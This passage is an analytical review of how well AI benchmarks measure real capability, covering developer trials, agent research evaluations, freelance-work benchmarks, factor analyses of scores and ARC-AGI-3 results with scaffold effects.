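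The SWE-bench scores could be accurate despite the trial's result, because the benchmark measures what an agent finishes alone, while the trial measured how long an expert takes with an assistant available. An agent that finishes half of its tasks can still slow an expert down, and one that finishes none can save time by finding the right file.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer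 finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

The missing tasks are the ones where people expected AI to help most, so the true saving is probably larger than the measured one. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but the experiment is very weak evidence of how much. To avoid the problem of missing tasks, researchers can ask people directly, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR tried to measure how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much time they saved, because people with AI may take on work they would otherwise have skipped. But the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points, so self-reported gains need careful reading.

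### Research without an answer key

The tasks in these studies came with a description of what to do. Research often starts without one, and part of the skill is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot have memorised the findings or look them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

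The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other is about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper's research question, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for experiments on rented processors, and full internet access.

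The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. This was better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about the engineering beforehand had predicted that the agents would hit errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tabular data paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after testing a few without success.

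The logs show that the agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tabular question, the agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time writing up the failure. Both agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

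Two papers are a very small sample, and the grading was not blind. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study did not compare the AI with a human researcher working to the same six-day deadline, and the original authors had taken far longer. Some of the failings are clear despite these limitations. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, for instance, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text.

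A poor scaffold might have held the agents back, so the researchers repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset of the right kind, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial ones, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. The researchers could not properly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

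### Two tests of paid work

Software and research are a small part of the economy. GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues published for OpenAI in 2025, and the Remote Labor Index both cover a wider range of professional work and compare AI output with human work. Their results suggest very different answers to how close AI is to doing that work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe GDPval as a set of specific tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, and they report that AI models were already close to human parity on it. They built their own benchmark from whole freelance projects. Of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, they kept the 43 that suited a standard test. They then hired 358 experienced freelancers, who supplied 550 past projects, and added some from other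 sources. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects remained, covering 23 of Upwork's categories. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product made by a person. The human work took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Those six were cheap projects, for which freelancers had charged $1,720 in total, compared with $143,991 for all 240.

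The rate has since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the results to July 2026, both give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. By the simple error formula, Fable 5's score has a margin of about 4.6 points, so its lead over the launch result is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance.

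Recent GDPval results are harder to interpret because the grading has changed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI designed the benchmark for expert human graders, but people commonly quote results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scores 1861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Fable 5. These are Elo points, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. They rank models against one another, so a score of 1861 does not show how often a professional's work would beat the model's.

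| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Specific tasks that many professions share | Whole freelance projects |
| Typical content | Writing, web searches, administration | Design, video, audio, architecture, data analysis |
| Judge | Human experts, or a language model in GDPval-AA | Three human evaluators |
| Recent top score found | 1861 Elo on GDPval-AA v2 (Claude Opus 5) | 15.8% or 16.1% of projects (Fable 5) |

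Some of the contrast arises because projects are larger than tasks, and a client needs every part of a project to be acceptable. If a project had ten parts and an agent did each of them well 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 11% of such projects. At 90% per part, it would complete 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent can do well on tasks and badly on projects made of similar tasks, and how a modest improvement in its reliability can triple its project score.

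The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to avoid the usual concentration on software, research and writing, at which models are already fairly good. The early agents' few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data graphics. Their failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a house that looked different from one view to the next, and floor plans that didn't match the sketches. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%. Many projects require looking at the result and noticing its faults, which the agents did badly.

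Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the evaluations were reliable, because almost every product failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of the products at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers audited the products that passed, so wrongful passes are unlikely, but wrongful failures would be harder to find.

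Neither benchmark covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They expect better scores to accompany real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. An agent that completed all 240 of its projects might therefore still be a poor project manager.

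### Scores that are too low

Tests can also understate a system's ability. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this both to how benchmarks work and to mistakes in particular ones. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, because the agent has sent too many requests in a short time, or because a button doesn't respond. A person watching a single run could clear the obstacle, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks, so the benchmark records a failure at a skill the agent may never have had the chance to use.

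Spending limits have a similar effect. In an experiment at Anthropic, it cost about $20,000 for agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Benchmark makers cannot spend that much on each of several hundred tasks, so they choose shorter tasks or set tight limits. An agent that needs more than the limit will fail, even if someone with an urgent problem would gladly pay for the work.

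Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish average performance from the best an agent can do. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. A benchmark that allows one attempt will show 20%, but the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89%. Which figure matters depends on the use. Somebody worried that an agent could find a way into a computer network should look at the 89%, because an attacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once. A company that wants its invoices processed should look at the 20%, unless it has a cheap way to recognise the attempt that worked.

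Scores can also depend heavily on the scaffold. In the first results on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects using typed commands and 0.8% operating a computer through the screen. That difference is only two projects, so it is weak evidence by itself. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models within a time limit, the published result for GPT-5.5 carries a note that somebody prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Without those prompts, the score would have reflected the agent's tendency to stop early as well as its skill at training models.

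CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published computational studies from the original code and data. Its makers declared it solved after a change of scaffold and corrections to the grading. Neither change makes a model more capable, so some of the earlier failures must have come from the test. Models have also improved at this work. Kirgis and colleagues mention related research in which recent models with openly available scaffolds reproduced published studies far better than models could two years before.

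Any failure could in principle be explained by saying that an untried scaffold would have worked, so this explanation needs evidence. The most direct test is to change the scaffold, the budget or the grader while keeping the model the same. If the score jumps, as it did on CORE-Bench, the old score was too low. If the model still fails after several reasonable changes, lack of ability becomes the better explanation.

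### Missing ability and faulty measurement

In the maintainer study, some of the gap comes from the measurement. The automatic score was 34.9 points higher than the acceptance rate, but adjusting for how often maintainers reject good human work removes about 11 of those points. The remaining 24 include failures at the task itself, where the repair broke other code or left the bug in place, and complaints about style. The style complaints are harder to classify because the agents didn't get a reviewer's comments and a second attempt. If one round of comments fixed the style, those points would reflect the limit of one attempt per task more than any limit in the model.

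Missing ability, in the same sense, explains little of the surprise in the developer trial. The AI's unreliable suggestions slowed the developers down, but so did the unusual setting. The experts' forecasts were wrong largely because the experts expected the AI's success on self-contained tasks to carry over to expert developers working on code they knew thoroughly.

The failures in the research study are the most likely to reflect a lack of ability. The agents had money left over, a reviewer that identified the problems, and in some cases days to fix them. A different model in a different scaffold then failed in much the same way. The agents lacked the judgement to recognise a weak result and start again, though this conclusion is provisional because the study covered only two questions and its reviewers were not blind. More time or a better scaffold might still change it. Grading error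 is unlikely to explain the failures, because the agents' own AI reviewer also declined to accept the papers.

Failures on the Remote Labor Index seem to have more than one cause. Corrupted files, which affected 17.6% of the early products, may be a fault in the scaffold or the file format, while a house that changes shape between two drawings suggests that the agent cannot check its own visual work. Scores rose from 2.5% to nearly 16%, but the Center for AI Safety tested the newer models with stronger scaffolds, so the rise could be due to either the models or the scaffolds. Running one of the older models in the new scaffold would show how much each contributed.

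## Do test scores still track a general ability?

The best argument for benchmarks is compatible with most of the faults described so far. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even when the subjects are quite different. Leaked questions may inflate one score and a lenient grader another, but if these errors are unrelated, they partly cancel when many scores are combined, so the combined score better reflects what the tests have in common. However, the errors may be related. A developer that trains on imitations of one benchmark probably does so for several, and combining the scores would not remove that error.

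Agreement between tests has long counted as evidence of construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an influential account that defines a construct by its relations to other constructs. Under this account, testers check whether their measurements correlate as those relations predict. Kearns (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. If a mathematics benchmark correlated as closely with a geography quiz as with other mathematics benchmarks, nobody could claim that it measured mathematics in particular, though it might still measure something general.

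Kearns collected the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which early language models did worse than the average person. The correlation between two sets averaged 0.64, where 1 means they rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The highest was 0.93, between two sets that involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11, between questions about sport and logic puzzles about liars.

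### One scale for many tests

Combining scores is awkward when different models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. If a = 2, the expected score is σ(2), or about 88%, for a model one unit above the difficulty and about 12% for a model one unit below. The slope a reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a lower slope because scores rise more gradually with capability. With a = 1, the model one unit above the difficulty would have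 an expected score of about 73%.

Models that have taken more than one test link the tests together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is about 1. It scores 12% on the harder one, which must therefore have a difficulty of about 2. A newer model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also about 2. The formula predicts that the newer model would score 98% on the easier benchmark.

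Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the published scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have been poorly linked to the rest. Adding the same number to every C and every D changes none of the predictions, so the researchers had to choose where the scale starts. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, to 0, and they set its slope to 1.

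The idea comes from item response theory, which test makers use to estimate people's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. On their capability scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but it continuously updates the data and numbers the scale differently.

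The single number fits the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Because those scores had helped to set the numbers, Ho and colleagues also ran a more demanding check against METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had a figure and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Combining flawed tests therefore predicted the time horizon better than a typical test did alone. The result is less impressive than it looks, because newer models tend to have higher values of both, and any two measures that rise over several years will agree to some extent. METR's figure also comes from another set of tests, so the result is little evidence about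 how models perform at paid work.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their scale. A capability of 3 has no meaning by itself, and they suggest thinking in terms of familiar differences, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The scale inherits the faults of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. Its values also depend on arbitrary choices about what counts as one benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double its influence. The scale also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that includes images, where Gemini models did better.

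### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis is an older way of looking for something common behind many scores. It treats each score as the sum of a part that comes from one or more hidden quantities, or factors, and a part peculiar to that test. With a single factor and all scores on a standard scale, this is

score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly the factor affects it. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and nothing else connects them, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers observe only the correlations and estimate the loadings from them. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which is 64% for a loading of 0.8.

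Kearns reviews three earlier studies of language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) used factor analysis. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis, a related method that does not account for errors specific to one test.

| Study | Models | Tests | Explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% of shared variation |
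| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard | 65.6% of all variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% of all variation |
| Kearns, basic model | 4,395 | 19 sets of puzzles | 72% of shared variation |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because shared variation excludes variation specific to a single test. The lowest figure also comes from the weakest study, by Burnell and colleagues. They had only 29 models, and their analysis did not fit the data well by the usual standards of social science. Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests using a theory of human cognitive abilities, with separate factors for abilities such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on one factor that affected every test and one narrower factor. They named the first Artificial General Ability, after the general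 factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

One factor usually explains a large part of the differences between models. That is good evidence that the tests have something in common, but factor analysis cannot identify what it is, so calling it "general ability" is the researchers' interpretation.

### Model size and shared training

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading scores because both increase with age. Kearns suspects that model size similarly makes benchmark scores correlate with one another. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The models in the thesis range from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion. To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating size to the score on each puzzle test, then correlated the differences between the actual scores and the curves. The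 average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs of tests became slightly negatively correlated.

Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between test scores, but leaves most of it unexplained. The general factor could still be real despite its link with size, because larger models may be more capable, just as older children read better than younger ones. The shoe-size comparison would undermine the general factor only if size raised test scores without raising ability.

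Shared training aims could make scores on different benchmarks correlate even without a general ability. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and a company that wants good results on all of them can collect practice material for each. Its models would then do well on many tests, while those of a company that cared less about benchmarks would do badly on many. This could happen even if the practice had little effect on other work. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments with practice problems give this explanation some support. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish it from a general ability. Results on tasks nobody has trained for could help, because a general ability should still improve performance there and practice for the tests should not.

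Kearns tries to separate size from ability with what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It first adjusts each score for guessing and stretches the ends of the scale, so that an S-shaped relationship becomes a straight line. It then assumes that

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

and that an adjusted score is a weighted sum of several capabilities plus an error peculiar to that test. Larger models thus tend to have higher capabilities, but two models of the same size can still differ. Kearns allowed for five capabilities, and the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first affects mainly simple counting and reading of formulas, the second deduction and an ear for sarcasm, and the third puzzles that require keeping track of objects over several steps, which mostly the largest models can do.

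Kearns concludes that the general factor was mainly a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own comparison makes that doubtful. When Kearns analysed the adjusted scores without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Adjusting the scores had broken up the dominant factor before size was added. The model also allows the capabilities to correlate with one another, and the three main ones all rise with size, so something general could still lie behind them.

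The thesis also tests how well the structured capabilities model predicts scores. Kearns left out one set of puzzles at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to scores on the missing set. Kearns then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for a version of Ruan and colleagues' method, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one set of puzzles about the order of events.

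Predicting a model's scores from its size alone gave a larger error than the structured capabilities model on all 19 sets, so a model's scores on other tests carry information that its size does not. This supports the defenders of benchmarks, though only for predicting one set of multiple-choice puzzles from other sets in the same collection. The 4,395 models are also less varied than one would expect from so large a sample. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results.

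### One number and uneven abilities

Models that rank high overall can still perform unevenly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, in which an overall score of 54% hid topic scores ranging from 27% to 74%. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) gives a more extreme case. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 90.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although the makers of both benchmarks say their tests measure mathematical reasoning.

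In a separate article, the same researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team, call it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that their abilities are jagged. This overstates the conflict, because factor analysis describes how models differ from one another. If every model wrote good code and drew bad floor plans, a single factor could still fit the scores perfectly, and Ho and colleagues' formula would assign a high difficulty to floor plans. The ranking of the models would be correct, but someone who saw only the ranking would not learn that even the best model drew bad floor plans.

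The ADeLe Team also object that the factors depend on which models are in the sample, and this objection is harder to answer. A factor can only reflect abilities in which those models differ. Nearly all current models write grammatical English, so grammar would not appear as a factor. An ability that all of them lack would be missing for the same reason, until a later model acquired it. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a related problem, since adding new models and tests can change the values of old ones.

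Changing samples may be one reason studies disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis by Burnham that found two in nearly the same data as their own. The larger factor corresponded roughly to Ho and colleagues' capability score. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

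### Profiles of demands and abilities

Zhou and colleagues start with the tasks instead of the differences between models. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates each task on 18 scales that they chose in advance, partly from research on human and animal cognition. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. They also measure separately how hard the answer is to guess.

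A written guide for each scale describes the levels, from 0 to 5 and above, with example tasks. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. This makes it likely that people can understand the scales, but it does not show that these 18 scales are the right ones.

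The researchers define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. To find it, they plot the model's success rate at each level. The questions at each level demand no more than that level on any other scale, so that a model doesn't get a lower score for knowledge of science because it failed the algebra in a chemistry question. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science.

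Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, use this case to show how an ability differs from an average. Llama answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but would not change the success rate at each level or the measured ability of 4.3. The measured ability also does not depend on which other models are in the study, though it does depend on the guides and on GPT-4o's reading of them.

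The profiles explain some results that look odd as plain percentages. The small model that scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard got 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 59.1% on GPQA. According to Zhou and colleagues, GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more knowledge of science, which this model partly lacks. A low GPQA score could therefore reflect either poor reasoning or poor knowledge. Similarly, a set of civil-service examination questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

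### Predicting success on new tasks

If the scales capture real abilities, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues trained a standard statistical program separately for each of 15 models, using each question's demand levels and the measure of how hard its answer is to guess. They then tested the predictions on three kinds of new question.

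The main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Using the model's average score as the prediction for every question also gives 0.5, because every question then has the same probability.

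| What the program had not seen | AUROC, weighted average over 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of each question. It did as well as the predictions from demand levels on familiar tasks (0.84) but slightly worse on unseen ones (0.79), and its performance dropped sharply on unseen benchmarks. The success rates predicted from demand levels were also close to the actual rates, differing by about 2 percentage points on unseen tasks and 4 on unseen benchmarks.

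Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports a more favorable result, with about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks, and the AUROC on unseen tasks is 0.85. An AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

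These results are the best evidence here that test results can help predict performance on tasks outside the test. They do not establish that 18 separate abilities exist. In a further analysis, Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set. A plain average is also a weak baseline for predicting results on individual questions. A fairer baseline would combine a single capability number with an estimated difficulty for each question, which is closer to what Ho and colleagues' formula does for whole benchmarks.

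Predictions on unseen benchmarks worsened most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For these models, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of very hard ones, and expect wider coverage to help. Later models have long since overtaken OpenAI's o1, the most capable model they tested, so the shortage of hard questions would be worse now. All the questions were in text, and hardly any required acting over many steps. The study did not test whether the predictions would carry over to work such as a freelance project or a week of research, which differs from these benchmarks far more than the benchmarks differ from one another.

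## Can a better test close the gap?

Zhou and colleagues' predictions were weakest where the test questions were too easy for the newer models, and most benchmarks eventually become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1, the set of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, is an example. By late November 2026, ten models were tied at 98.5% on it in *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, the same ten scored between 89.2% and 95.8%.

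Writing harder questions is one way to address saturation, but it doesn't help with leaked answers or badly chosen tasks. Test designers have tried several other fixes, all much simpler than building a realistic workplace for the agent.

### New questions and secret questions

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench therefore collects problems from programming contests as they appear and records the date of each, so that evaluators can test a model using only problems newer than its training data.

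Using only contest problems published after a model's training data ended makes its score less precise, because there are fewer of them. Suppose there are 60 suitable problems and the model solves half. By the simple error formula, the margin is about 13 points either way. The newest models, which people most want to compare, have the fewest usable problems. Contests also get harder or easier over time, so comparing a model tested in spring with one tested in autumn requires running both on the same problems.

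A secret test set can stay the same for years, which keeps scores comparable. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the developer's computers, where they could end up in training data. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, accepting a small risk of leaks, and reserves a fully private set for its competition.

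Keeping test puzzles secret or replacing them with new ones doesn't stop developers from training models on imitations. In an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat. Once the model has practised on millions of puzzles, few of the hidden ones will be very different from something it has practised.

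ARC Prize believes that this has happened, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stands for which colour. But the model correctly matched numbers to colours, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". It had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training. But that material might have been articles about the test, and knowing the colour code doesn't show how many points the model gained from practice.

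The competition shows how far a specialised system can get. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small can hardly have much general ability, so solving a third of the puzzles evidently doesn't require it.

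### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and noticing what changes, then plan how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

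The designers took care to make the games new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had finished. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim doesn't mean a typical person would finish them all.

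The score depends on how few moves the agent needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. If a person needs h moves for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that beat the person. Here h is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An agent that takes 40 moves where the person took 20 gets 25%. Thinking between moves is free. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total, so an agent that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck earns 6.7% for that game.

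At the March release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games. An agent could score about the same by matching people on the first level of four games and failing everything else. Scores then rose very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers the July results, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the September results, and Faisal covers several later ones.

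| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's basic setup | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's basic setup, now called the Standard harness, is the same for every model. The model sees the game, chooses a move, and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for its own products. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long (compaction).

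OpenAI had complained about the basic setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The model was the same, so the 25-point gain came from the scaffold. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on these games, so the claim that people can solve all of them doesn't mean that the average person would score close to 100%.

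ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the complaint. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

The 62.7% therefore measures both learning the game and writing good notes about it. Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for the next changes to two mechanisms. The 99.9% is for a model that can also use its earlier reasoning. This is closer to how the human testers played, since they could remember their thoughts between moves. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies because it is the same for every model.

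The higher figure still depends on the model as well as the scaffold. Some scaffolds contain people's knowledge of a particular game. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter instead manages memory, which helps a weaker model much less. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the harder hidden ones. Most of that difference must come from the model.

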